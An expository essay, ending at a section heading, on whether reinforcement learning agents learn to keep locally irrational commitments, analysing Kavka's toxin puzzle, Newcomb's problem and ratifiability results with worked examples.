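# Can reinforcement learning agents learn to keep commitments that are locally irrational to keep?

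## What is Kavka's puzzle, and what would it mean for a learning agent to face it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, uses numerical rewards to improve its behaviour by trial and error. Kavka's toxin puzzle is a thought experiment in the philosophy of rational choice about a person who would profit from intending to do something unpleasant but would gain nothing by doing it. Both bear on commitment, which here means a course of action that an agent settles on in advance but is still free to abandon when the time comes. Keeping a commitment is *locally irrational* when, at the moment of acting, some alternative would have better consequences for the agent from then on. People sometimes keep such commitments, and often do well because others know that they keep them. It is less clear that a system that learns from rewards would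 learn to do the same, since breaking the commitment brings a higher reward at the moment of acting.

### The billionaire's offer

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined an eccentric billionaire with a vial of toxin that makes whoever drinks it painfully ill for a day but does no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay a person a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the person intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that the person has every reason to trust checks for the intention. If the scanner finds it, the money reaches the person's bank by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking. The contract doesn't require the person to drink, so they are free to change their mind once they have the money.

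Kavka stipulates that the person would happily put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. The billionaire, however, is paying for the intention to drink, not for the illness. The obvious plan is to collect the money and skip the toxin, but someone with that plan at midnight does not intend to drink. Intending now and changing one's mind after midnight fails for the same reason, because a person who already expects to back out has at most an intention to form an intention. The person then investigates past offers, hoping to find that earlier winners were the people who drank. A nephew who works as a private investigator finds that nobody has had the offer before (or, in an alternative that Kavka adds in brackets, that past winners drank less often than past losers). As midnight approaches, the person can only grit their teeth and mutter resolutions.

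Kavka's explanation of these failures comes down to five steps.

1. When the afternoon comes, the money is either in the account or it is not, and drinking cannot change which.
2. The person will therefore have no reason to drink, and a good reason not to: a day of sickness.
3. The person can work this out before midnight.
4. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself, so nobody can intend an act while seeing no reason for it and a substantial reason against it.
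5. So the person cannot form the intention, although having it would be worth a million dollars.

The argument depends mainly on step 4. Kavka defends it by pointing out that if intentions were inner commands, the person could watch the clock, issue the command at midnight and collect the money, and there would be no puzzle. He thinks reasons for action constrain what people intend in much the same way that evidence constrains what they believe. Nobody can believe that the moon is made of cheese just because a billionaire offers money for the belief.

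Kavka is a little more cautious than the list suggests. He writes that the person cannot form the intention, or would have extreme difficulty forming it, without exotic tricks. He also doesn't settle what the fully rational response would be. When reasons for intending conflict with reasons for acting, he thinks the person must give up rational action, rational intention, or some other part of their rationality, such as the correct belief that winning does not require drinking. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen reject step 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports that they consider drinking rational when it completes a plan that the person did well to adopt.

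The puzzle also assumes a scanner that never errs. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaced it with a detector of adjustable accuracy, and put the accuracy of present-day lie detection at about 70 to 80 per cent for both true and false statements. The payment rewards a disposition only to the extent that the detector can identify who has it, so if the detector does no better than chance, an honest intention earns no more than a lie.

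### Hitchhikers and nuclear threats

Philosophers have found the same structure in many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls situations "autonomous benefit cases" when an agent benefits from forming an intention but not from carrying out the act. Timing also matters in the toxin puzzle. The agent benefits first, because someone detects its disposition, and the act that the disposition calls for comes later and only makes the agent worse off.

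Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a similar case without a brain scanner. A man's car breaks down at midnight in the desert. He stops the only other driver for miles and offers her a large reward if she takes him home, where his money is. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always betrays him. He also knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, so he knows that he will not pay. His face shows it, and she drives off. As in Kavka's puzzle, he cannot simply decide to pay, however much the decision would be worth to him, because he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

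Decision theorists now usually tell the story with a driver who is selfish and expert at reading faces. The AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes it as a problem in which an agent must give up something later to obtain something earlier. Another entry on the AI Alignment Forum adds that the driver need not be infallible. If the hitchhiker values his life far more than the fare, being honestly willing to pay is valuable even when the driver reads faces only fairly well.

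Kavka came to the toxin puzzle from nuclear strategy. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a nation whose only reliable protection against a nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. Bluffing is risky because the rival would probably learn of the bluff through leaks or espionage, so the nation needs a real intention to retaliate. Yet if the attack came, retaliation would kill many millions of civilians and might do much worse, and Kavka takes the moral reasons against it to be conclusive. He concludes that a nation both rational and moral could not form the intention that would protect it. The reasons against following through need not be moral, as in his example of a small country that can deter a larger one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal.

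A nation has to carry out a deterrent threat only if the threat fails, whereas in the toxin puzzle a person who succeeds in forming the intention still has to drink the toxin to keep it. This difference matters a good deal for learning, because a nation with a perfect deterrent would never find out what retaliation is like, while a person who regularly won the billionaire's money and kept faith would be ill every time.

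### Newcomb's problem

Kavka's puzzle is related to the more famous Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The predictor put a million dollars in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that the agent would take both.

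There is a good argument for each choice. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more than taking only that box. But if the predictor is right 99 times in 100, people who take only the opaque box receive 990,000 dollars on average, and people who take both receive 11,000. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects and recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect on learning that it has been done, and recommends taking only the opaque box.

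Kavka's toxin puzzle differs from Newcomb's problem in what the agent can see before acting. Newcomb's agent chooses without knowing whether the predictor filled the box, so the choice is still evidence about the contents. Kavka's person can check a bank statement before the afternoon, when the toxin is to be drunk. Once they have seen the million in the account, drinking is not even good evidence of being richer. A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same feature, and the AI Alignment Forum puts Parfit's hitchhiker in the same class. On that account, causal and evidential reasoners both die in the desert because both would refuse to pay the driver once they had reached town.

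| Case | What brings the benefit | The costly act | What the agent knows when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | A scanner detects the intention to drink | Drinking | The money has arrived |
| Hitchhiker | A driver reads the willingness to pay | Paying | The rescue has happened |
| Deterrent threat | A rival learns of the willingness to retaliate | Retaliating | The threat has failed |
| Newcomb's problem | A predictor foresees the choice of one box | Leaving 1,000 dollars behind | Nothing about whether the box is full |

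### Commitments, ropes and punishments

Kavka forbids the easy ways to win the billionaire's money. The person's son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests signing a legal agreement to give everything the person owns to a political party they hate if they don't drink the toxin, or hiring a hitman to kill them if they don't. Either arrangement would work because it would give the person an excellent reason to drink. But the person's daughter, a lawyer, has read the billionaire's contract and reports that it rules out all such arrangements.

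The son proposes precommitment, which means acting in advance to remove or penalise the option of abandoning a plan. The standard example is Odysseus, who had his companions tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more ordinary example, a workplace pension scheme that deducts contributions automatically, charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Someone who stays in the scheme because of the penalty is not resisting temptation in Kavka's sense, since the penalty has made staying the better option.

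An agent that keeps a promise because it is enforced also looks committed from the outside. Suppose the billionaire came back every week and refused to deal again with anyone who had taken the money and not drunk the toxin. A person who drank this week to stay eligible for next week's million would be acting prudently, with no help from an earlier resolution. Courts, reputations and partners who walk away can all give an agent this kind of reason to keep its promise, even if it did nothing beforehand to limit its own options.

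Keeping to a plan is locally rational if, at the moment of acting, what can still follow from keeping to it is better than what can still follow from dropping it, whether because of a rope, a fine or an angry partner. In Kavka's puzzle, keeping to the plan leads to the worse outcome, and the agent is free to drop it. The same test applies to machines. If an engineer adds a bonus to a program's rewards for drinking the toxin, the bonus makes drinking locally rational, just as hiring a hitman to enforce the plan would for a person. The engineer then learns nothing about whether the program would keep a commitment without the bonus.

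### What a reinforcement learner is

A reinforcement learning agent moves through a series of states, or situations. A state in chess is the arrangement of the pieces, and one state in Kavka's story is the afternoon when the money is in the account and the vial is on the table. In each state the agent takes an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then returns a reward, which is a number, and a new state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and training usually consists of many episodes.

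The agent's *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The agent learns by improving its policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal as a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, and notes that this is an instance of maximising expected utility, the principle that philosophers dispute in Newcomb's problem.

Many systems give less weight to later rewards through a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29. A small $\gamma$ makes an agent short-sighted. Kavka's puzzle arises even without discounting, because an agent that weighted all rewards equally would still gain nothing by drinking in the afternoon. Discounting makes the bargain look better in advance,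 since the payment comes before the illness.

To choose well, an agent needs to look past the next reward. A state can bring a low reward now and still be a good place to be, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, if it usually leads to states with high ones. The quantity that captures this for actions is the *action value*, the expected future reward of taking an action in a state and following the policy afterwards:

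$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s,\ a,\ \text{then } \pi \,\right].$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the present action, $r_1$ the reward for the next one, and so on. The subscript on $q$ shows that the value depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that value functions make sense only relative to a policy. The sum starts with the present action, so it leaves out rewards the agent has already collected, which is equally important for Kavka's puzzle. Once the money is in the bank, the action value of drinking includes the illness but not the million. In these terms, an action is locally irrational when another action in the same state has a higher action value.

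Learning algorithms fall into two broad families, with many hybrids. A value-based agent estimates action values from experience and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the classic example, keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action and, after every step, adjusts the relevant one towards what the agent has just observed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) explains why learning these values is useful: an agent that knew the exact values of all its actions could get the best policy by picking the highest-valued action in each state. That result assumes the usual setting, where rewards depend on states and actions, whereas Kavka's billionaire pays for what the agent is disposed to do.

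A value-based agent mostly takes the action it currently rates highest, but it also explores by sometimes trying others. Without exploration, it might never discover that it had underrated an action. Designers often make it explore by having it act at random on a small fraction of steps. An exploring agent that had settled on leaving the toxin alone would therefore still drink it now and then.

Policy-gradient methods work on the policy itself. The policy has adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters $\theta$, which in modern systems are the weights of a neural network. Training estimates in which direction a small change of the parameters would raise the expected total reward $V$, and takes a step that way:

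$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta V,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this rule as one of the standard ways to improve a policy. No ranking of actions is necessary for it, although many practical versions estimate values too, in order to steady the learning.

The two families correspond fairly well to an observation Kavka made about intentions in 1978. He described a deliberately formed intention as the end of one act, forming it, and the beginning of another, carrying it out. We can therefore judge an intention by the consequences of having it or by the consequences of acting on it. Reinforcement learning has a measure for each. A policy's expected total reward, taken from the start of the episode, includes the billionaire's payment, while the action value of drinking, taken in the afternoon, excludes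 it.

### From intentions to policies

A Q-learning agent has a table of numbers and a policy-gradient agent has a set of parameters, but neither obviously has intentions. To put such an agent in the person's place, we need a substitute for intention. The natural candidate is the agent's disposition, meaning what its policy would do in a given situation, whether or not that situation arises. The scanner then measures the probability the policy assigns to drinking the toxin once the agent has the money, and the billionaire pays based on that probability.

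This makes parts of the puzzle more precise. An agent can no longer pass the scan by intending to drink and then changing its mind, because the scanner would detect that a policy that backs out in the afternoon is one that does not drink. The exception is a learner whose policy changes between the scan and the afternoon, which could pass the scan honestly and still refuse the toxin. Dispositions also come in degrees. A policy can drink three times in ten, whereas Kavka's machine reports only whether an intention is present.

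Replacing an intention to drink with a policy's disposition to drink mainly leaves out the agent's reasons. Kavka describes intentions as "dispositions to act which are based on reasons to act", but a policy that drinks because its parameters happened to start out that way would still collect the full payment. Kavka would not accept that as a rational intention. He allows that some exceptional people might produce a disposition in themselves merely by pledging to act, but denies that it would count, because it would not rest on their view of the reasons for the act. A machine that learned to drink would therefore not refute his argument, which is that a rational person could not form the intention to drink in this situation. No such impossibility applies to policies, which can have any probability of drinking between 0 and 1, and the open question is which probability training produces.

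The billionaire's contract forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, and training an agent by rewriting its parameters somewhat resembles hypnosis. It more closely resembles a manoeuvre in Kavka's paper on deterrence, where a defender who cannot sincerely threaten retaliation hands the decision to a vengeful person, an automatic machine, or the defender's own re-educated future self, any of which would retaliate. A strict reader could say that an agent trained to drink the toxin had won by a forbidden gimmick. The reply is that a reinforcement learner has no other way of acquiring dispositions, so a ban on training would leave it with whatever policy it started from.

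The learner's circumstances also differ from the person's. Step 3 of the argument requires foresight, which a simple Q-learner lacks. It never reasons before midnight about the following afternoon, and it learns the value of drinking only by drinking. It also meets the offer thousands of times, while Kavka's person meets it once. The nephew looked for a record of whether earlier winners drank and what they were paid. A learner has such a record, made up entirely of its own past choices and rewards.

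## When is a commitment worth anything to a reinforcement learner?

The ability to keep a commitment is worth nothing in the standard problems of reinforcement learning. These problems are *Markov decision processes*, in which the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The agent observes the state and discounts rewards exponentially, by $\gamma^k$ for a delay of $k$ steps. Under these conditions, an agent that reconsiders its plan at every step and switches whenever a better one is available does at least as well as an agent that always sticks to its plan.

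### Why reconsidering costs nothing

The reason comes from dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed to solve long decision problems one stage at a time. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) stated the principle of optimality: whatever state an optimal policy starts in, its remaining decisions must be optimal for every state it leads to.

Bellman offered the principle as intuitive, but a short argument supports it. Suppose a plan is best at the start, but in some state it reaches, a different continuation would have a higher value. A new plan could follow the old one to that state and then take the better continuation. Its rewards would be the same before the switch and higher after it, so it would be better from the start, which contradicts the assumption that the old plan was best.

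Precommitment is useless in such problems for the same reason. It only shrinks the set of plans the agent can carry out, and the agent will still follow the best plan without it.

Bellman also concluded that an agent doesn't need to work out its whole sequence of decisions in advance, because a rule that gives the right decision for the current state is enough. Q-learning relies on this when it stores one number for each state-action pair and nothing about plans.

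Some reinforcement learners follow plans that last many steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) called these plans *options* in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option consists of a policy to follow, a set of states in which the agent may start it, and a rule for when it ends. An option for opening a door, for example, might include reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and end when the door is open. An agent that treats options as indivisible has to finish each one before it chooses again.

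Sutton and colleagues studied an agent that may interrupt an option partway. At each step it compares the value of carrying on with the value of choosing afresh, and it switches only when choosing afresh is worth more. They proved that, from any starting state, this agent's expected return is at least as high as that of an agent that always carries on, and strictly higher if it has some chance of reaching a point where it would switch. The proof first considers a single interruption. The two agents behave the same way up to that point, and from then on the interrupting agent has the higher expected return. Repeating the argument covers an agent that interrupts every time choosing afresh is worth more.

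In one example, an agent crosses an open space using seven controllers, each of which heads straight for a different landmark. If the agent must reach each landmark it heads for before switching controllers, its best route takes 600 steps. Switching as soon as another controller looks better lets it cut corners and arrive in 474 steps, while the shortest possible route takes 425. In another example, an agent must move a mass from one resting point to another using two controllers. Running each controller to completion makes the mass stop halfway and takes over 200 steps. Letting the agent switch early reduces that to 121.

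However, the theorem compares true values, so an agent with poor estimates could lose by switching. Options can also be useful to an agent that never finishes one. Sutton and colleagues compared two ways of planning in a grid of four rooms with the goal in a doorway. After two rounds of calculation, planning with options that led from room to room had given every state an accurate value, while planning with single steps had left most states at their starting value of zero. Planning with options saved computation, but that is no reason to finish an option once a better one is available.

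### Where the argument breaks down

The argument about switching plans assumes that the rewards before the switch do not depend on what the agent would do after it. It also assumes that the agent weighs later rewards in the same proportions when it reaches the switch as it did at the start, and that it can change its behaviour in one state without changing it elsewhere. Commitment can become valuable when any of these three assumptions is false.

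Exponential discounting keeps the relative weights of future rewards fixed as time passes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 in five days is worth 5.90 today and a reward of 12 in seven days is worth 5.74. Five days later the values are 10 and 9.72, so the agent still prefers the first reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states that no other form of discounting guarantees this consistency, although *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studied a wider class in which the discounting changes with the agent's age. An agent whose preferences shift may want to bind its later self. An agent that cannot tell two states apart has a different problem, because it must follow the same rule in both, and a change that helps in one may do harm in the other.

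Kavka's puzzle violates the assumption about earlier rewards, because the billionaire pays in the morning for what the person is disposed to do in the afternoon. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives a general definition of such problems. It calls them *Newcomblike decision processes*, or more plainly, policy-dependent environments, and their rewards and transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as on its state and action.

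The main example is a self-driving car. If one car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers would not know which style it had picked, so they would treat it the same either way. This trial would probably favour careful driving, since fewer accidents would outweigh the longer journeys. But if a company sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. Careful driving will then take more time and have less of a safety benefit than in the trial, because the trial varied the car's actions but not what other drivers believed about its policy.

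Economists have known about a similar problem since the 1970s. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, though, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build houses unless the law forbids it, and the army's engineers then build the levees. If people had known that the government would refuse to protect them, they would not have built there.

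Kydland and Prescott stressed that short-sightedness is not the cause. Their policymaker considers the whole future at each decision, but by then has no reason to count the effect its policy has already had on people who expected it. They thought methods like Bellman's suited situations where outcomes depend only on the current state and on past and present decisions. These methods are unsuitable when outcomes also depend on expectations about future decisions, even if those expectations are imperfect.

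### The toxin process

The *toxin process*, a small numerical version of Kavka's puzzle, makes the conflict easy to calculate. The payment adds 10 to the agent's reward, and drinking subtracts 1. The only variable is $d$, the probability that the policy drinks once the agent has the money. Each episode is one day.

1. In the morning the payer reads $d$ and pays 10 with probability $d$. If the payer does not pay, the episode ends with a total reward of 0.
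2. In the afternoon an agent that has the money sees that it has arrived. It then either drinks, for a reward of −1, or refuses, for a reward of 0, and the episode ends.

Wapner used the same ten-to-one ratio in his worked example, with a million dollars against an illness he valued at 100,000. The toxin process leaves out discounting because everything happens within a day.

The *value in advance* of a policy, written $J$, is its expected total reward judged before the episode begins. The agent receives the money with probability $d$. When it does, it has gained 10 and goes on to lose 1 with probability $d$, an expected loss of $d$. So

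$$J(d) = d\,(10 - d) = 10d - d^2.$$

A policy that always refuses has a value of 0, one that drinks half the time has a value of 4.75, and one that always drinks has a value of 9. The slope of $J$ is $10 - 2d$, which is positive for every $d$ from 0 to 1, so judged in advance, a policy that is more likely to drink is always better. For example, raising $d$ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 1 to the expected payment and only 0.11 to the expected penalty for drinking.

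In the afternoon, however, drinking has an action value of −1 and refusing 0, whatever $d$ is, so drinking is locally irrational under every policy, including the one that earns the most. An agent that changed "drink" to "refuse" in the paid state would gain 1 in the afternoon but lose 10 in the morning.

Bellman's *optimality equation* fails for the same reason. It requires each state's value under the best policy to equal the highest action value in that state. In the paid state the highest action value is 0, but the policy that is best in advance gets −1. Bell and colleagues point out that the equation also fails in Newcomb's problem. In their version, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one under any fixed policy. But a policy that takes one box with probability $p$ earns $5 + 5p$ on average, so the best policy always takes one box.

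The toxin process has a best policy that doesn't randomise only because the toxin is fairly mild. If drinking reduced the reward by 8, the value in advance would be $10d - 8d^2$, which is highest at $d = 0.625$, where it is 3.125. Always drinking would earn only 2. An agent that drank more often would receive more payments but would also be ill more often, and beyond $d = 0.625$ the added illness would outweigh the added payments. Bell and colleagues observe that an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, while some policy-dependent environments have no such policy.

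A payer can set up the toxin process without a brain scanner. Bell and colleagues note that even when nobody can extract the exact probabilities from an agent's code, someone can estimate them by sampling the agent's behaviour. One sample is enough here. The payer could run a copy of the agent through a simulated afternoon and pay the real agent if the copy drinks. The copy drinks with probability $d$, so the real agent receives the money with probability $d$, as the process requires.

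### What the payer reads

Small changes to the payer can turn the toxin process into an ordinary problem. Suppose the payer, like the billionaire who came back every week, looks at the agent's record instead of its policy. It makes the offer every day and pays 10 each morning to any agent that has never refused to drink after being paid.

Let $\gamma$ be the daily discount factor, and take an agent that already has today's money. If it refuses, its future reward is 0. If it drinks today and every day after, it loses 1 now and gains 9 on each following day:

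$$-1 + 9\gamma + 9\gamma^2 + \dots = -1 + \frac{9\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Drinking is worth at least as much as refusing when $9\gamma \geq 1 - \gamma$, that is, when $\gamma \geq 0.1$. The agent is indifferent at $\gamma = 0.1$, and only an extremely impatient agent, with a lower $\gamma$, would refuse. At $\gamma = 0.9$, drinking is worth 80 more than refusing.

The calculation gives the same answer before the first payment. At that point, always drinking is worth $9/(1-\gamma)$ and refusing on the first afternoon is worth 10, so drinking is better when $\gamma$ is above 0.1. The best plan in the morning is also the best plan in the afternoon, as Bellman's principle implies once the state includes the agent's record.

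A known final day shows that the agent drinks only to get the next payment. If the offer lasts exactly a week and the agent doesn't discount, its best policy is to drink on the first six days and refuse on the seventh. That earns 64, one more than drinking every day. The payer still pays on the last morning because it looks only at past behavior. A payer that read the policy would withhold the last payment because it would see the planned refusal.

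How engineers divide training into episodes can also matter. If each episode ends in the evening, the learner adds up rewards only to the end of that day and leaves out the payment it would lose tomorrow. This is equivalent to setting the daily discount factor to 0. The learner would value drinking at −1 and refusing at 0, even if the payer had a perfect memory.

Kydland and Prescott made a similar distinction between records and policies. They granted that ordinary control methods would be appropriate if people formed expectations mechanically from past prices, but they found that assumption hard to defend because a change of administration alters expectations at once, before the new government has any record. Similarly, if an engineer replaced an agent's policy, a payer that read policies would respond at once, while a payer that read records would respond only after the new policy had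 acted.

Suppose instead that a payer predicts only whether the agent will drink that day, with 90 per cent accuracy, and pays 10 if it predicts drinking. The agent acts every afternoon without seeing whether the payment has come. Drinking brings an average of $0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8$ and refusing brings $0.1 \times 10 = 1$. Wapner obtained the same ratio, 800,000 dollars against 100,000, for people who state their intentions honestly to a detector that recognises honesty 90 per cent of the time. But he judged that his model failed as advice because, as Kavka had argued, drinking cannot change the bank balance.

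A Q-learner averages the rewards that follow each action, without reasoning about what drinking can change, so whether it learns to drink depends on when the engineer records the payment as a reward. If the engineer records it after the act, drinking is followed by an average reward of 8 and refusing by an average of 1, and the learner learns to drink. Bell and colleagues say that a predictor of this kind fits within a regular Markov decision process, and recording the payment after the act is how to fit it in.

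If the engineer credits the payment before the act and changes nothing else, each episode has the same total reward as before, but the action values no longer include the payment. Drinking is worth −1 and refusing is worth 0, so the learner refuses and earns 1 per episode when it could have earned 8.

Training normally should not reinforce an action for rewards obtained before it, and OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves this for policy-gradient methods. In an ordinary problem, once the state is known, an earlier reward is unrelated to which action the agent now picks, so on average it contributes nothing to the update. An accurate forecast makes the reward and the action related, because the money tends to arrive on the days when the agent is about to drink.

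| Payer | Future reward from drinking | Future reward from refusing | Policy that earns most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy | −1 | 0 | Always drink |
| Reads the record | $-1 + 9\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | 0 | Always drink, if $\gamma$ is above 0.1 |
| Forecasts the act; reward booked after it | 8 | 1 | Always drink |
| Forecasts the act; reward booked before it | −1 | 0 | Always drink |

Late booking does not help when the payer reads the policy. In the toxin process it would add 10 to both action values in the paid state, so drinking would be worth 9 and refusing 10. Refusing would still have the higher value if the payment were also hidden from the agent, because a payer that reads $d$ pays equally often on days when the agent happens to drink and days when it happens to refuse. Late booking also does not help against a forecaster if the agent can see the money before it acts, since the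 payment again adds 10 to both action values. The person in Kavka's puzzle can see the money, and the contract forbids them to forget the main facts of the situation.

The agent also learns different things from exploring in the two cases. Suppose it usually refuses to drink but drinks on one afternoon in twenty to explore. A forecaster of single acts usually pays on those days and not on others, so the agent learns from its trials that drinking goes with being paid. A payer that reads the policy pays on one morning in twenty, whether or not the agent is about to drink, so each trial drink only lowers the agent's reward by 1.

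## Does an agent that learns the values of actions learn to keep the commitment?

An agent that learns action values and keeps exploring does not learn to drink the toxin. In 2021 Bell and colleagues proved a theorem that covers this case. It concerns policy-dependent environments in which a small change to the policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly.

Such an environment has finitely many states and actions, and its transition function $T(s,a,\pi)$ and reward function $R(s,a,s',\pi)$ take the policy as an extra input. Both functions are defined even for actions that the policy never takes, so there is a defined reward for taking one box even when the agent's policy is always to take two.

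The toxin process meets the smoothness condition because the chance of payment equals $d$. A payer that paid every agent with $d$ above one half, and no others, would violate it. An agent would then earn $10 - d$ for any $d$ above one half, so it could always earn more by drinking slightly less often while keeping $d$ above one half, and no policy would be best.

The agents in the theorem keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of each action value and choose actions by one of two common rules. An *ε-greedy* agent takes the highest-rated action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and one of the others with probability $\varepsilon$. A *softmax* agent takes each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$. It chooses almost evenly when the temperature $\beta$ is high and nearly always takes the highest-rated action when $\beta$ is low. Designers usually lower $\varepsilon$ or $\beta$ during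 training so that the agent ends up taking only its highest-rated actions.

### Ratifiable policies

A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it ever takes has the highest action value available, given that the agent follows this very policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q_\pi(s,a) = \max_{b}\, q_\pi(s,b).$$

A policy is *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it takes have the same value, even if some action it never takes would be better. The name comes from ratificationism, a view in philosophical decision theory. Roughly, this is the view that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects are the best ones given that the agent has made it. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and each action drawn from it as an act. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires ratifiability, but the theorem holds either way.

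In their version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor reads the agent's policy and fills the opaque box with the same probability that the agent takes only that box. Taking only the opaque box gives a reward of 10 if it is full and 0 if it is empty. Taking both boxes gives 15 if the opaque box is full and 5 if it is empty.

| Policy | Average from one box | Average from both | Policy earns | Strongly ratifiable? |
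|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 10 | 15 | 10 | No |
| One box half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | No |
| Always both | 0 | 5 | 5 | Yes |

The only strongly ratifiable policy here earns the least, but in other games a strongly ratifiable policy can earn the most. Suppose two players each choose $a$ or $b$, and each receives 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing if they differ. If the agent's opponent draws its action from the agent's own policy, three policies are strongly ratifiable: always choosing $a$, always choosing $b$, and choosing $a$ with probability 1/3. Their average earnings are 2, 1 and 2/3, respectively. Ratifiability only means that the agent cannot gain by changing its actions while the environment continues to respond to its old policy.

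According to the theorem, if a value-based agent's policy converges, it converges to a policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state the agent keeps visiting. This holds if the agent takes only its highest-rated actions in the limit and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges.

1. Suppose the policy settles down to some limit $\pi_\infty$. The environment responds smoothly to the policy, so it settles down too, and the agent is in effect learning in an ordinary fixed environment.
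2. The agent's estimates therefore approach the true action values under $\pi_\infty$.
3. Suppose some action is worse than the best one by an amount $\delta$. Once the errors in the estimates are small enough, that action's estimate stays at least $\delta/2$ below the highest.
4. The agent takes such actions with a probability that shrinks to zero, so $\pi_\infty$ never takes them.

Step 2 holds for Q-learning if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. It also holds for SARSA, a related algorithm that updates each estimate using the action the agent takes next instead of the one it rates highest. The theorem extends to neural networks if their estimates converge to the right values.

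Bell and colleagues also proved that every smooth environment has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. For any policy, one can freeze the environment as it responds to that policy and collect all the policies that would be best in the frozen version. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some policy belongs to its own collection, which makes it strongly ratifiable, but a learner won't necessarily find it.

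An earlier experiment seems to contradict the result for Newcomb's problem. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) applied SARSA, an unmodified reinforcement learning algorithm, to the problem. It reached the solution with the highest expected utility, which was to take one box when the predictor was accurate enough. But their predictor forecast single acts with a fixed accuracy, so taking one box could have the higher action value, as drinking does when an engineer records a forecaster's payment after the act.

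### What happens in the toxin process

In the toxin process, drinking is locally irrational under every policy, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always refuse. A value-based agent that converges while continuing to explore gets a reward of about 0, when it could have had 9.

The agent may learn to refuse after a single drink. Suppose a Q-learner starts with both estimates at 0 and moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each reward it observes. Its first drink lowers the estimate for drinking to −0.1. Refusing gives a reward of 0, so its estimate stays at 0, and the agent rates refusing higher from then on.

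If the learner also keeps a value estimate for the morning, it does in a sense record what it loses by this. The estimate is 9 while the agent always drinks and falls towards 0 as it learns to refuse. But the agent has no choice to make in the morning, and Q-learning uses the values of later states to correct those of earlier ones, never the reverse, so the falling morning estimate has no effect on the afternoon's values.

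Exploration makes the agent richer, which is the opposite of its usual effect on an agent that has already found its preferred action. Suppose the agent refuses by preference but drinks one time in ten to explore. The payer reads a $d$ of 0.1, so the agent earns

$$J(0.1) = 0.1 \times (10 - 0.1) = 0.99$$

per day on average. If its designers cut exploration to one time in a hundred, it earns only 0.0999. A softmax agent with accurate estimates drinks 27 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and earns 2.62. At a temperature of 0.5 it drinks 12 per cent of the time and earns 1.18. It never drinks as often as half the time, however high the temperature, because it always rates refusing higher. Lowering the temperature during training, which is normally good practice, steadily removes the little commitment that the agent had.

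The paid state also becomes rarer as the agent learns to refuse. At $d = 0.1$ the agent sees the money on one day in ten and drinks on one in ten of those days, so it tries the toxin once in a hundred days. At $d = 0.01$ it tries it once in ten thousand days. Some common schedules then reduce exploration too fast to meet the theorem's conditions. If the agent explores with probability $1/t$ on day $t$, it drinks on that day with probability $1/t^2$, so its expected number of drinks over an endless run is less than two. With a slower schedule such as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the agent never stops drinking occasionally. The difference matters little for an agent that already refuses, since its estimates already rank the two actions correctly.

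### A commitment kept by accident

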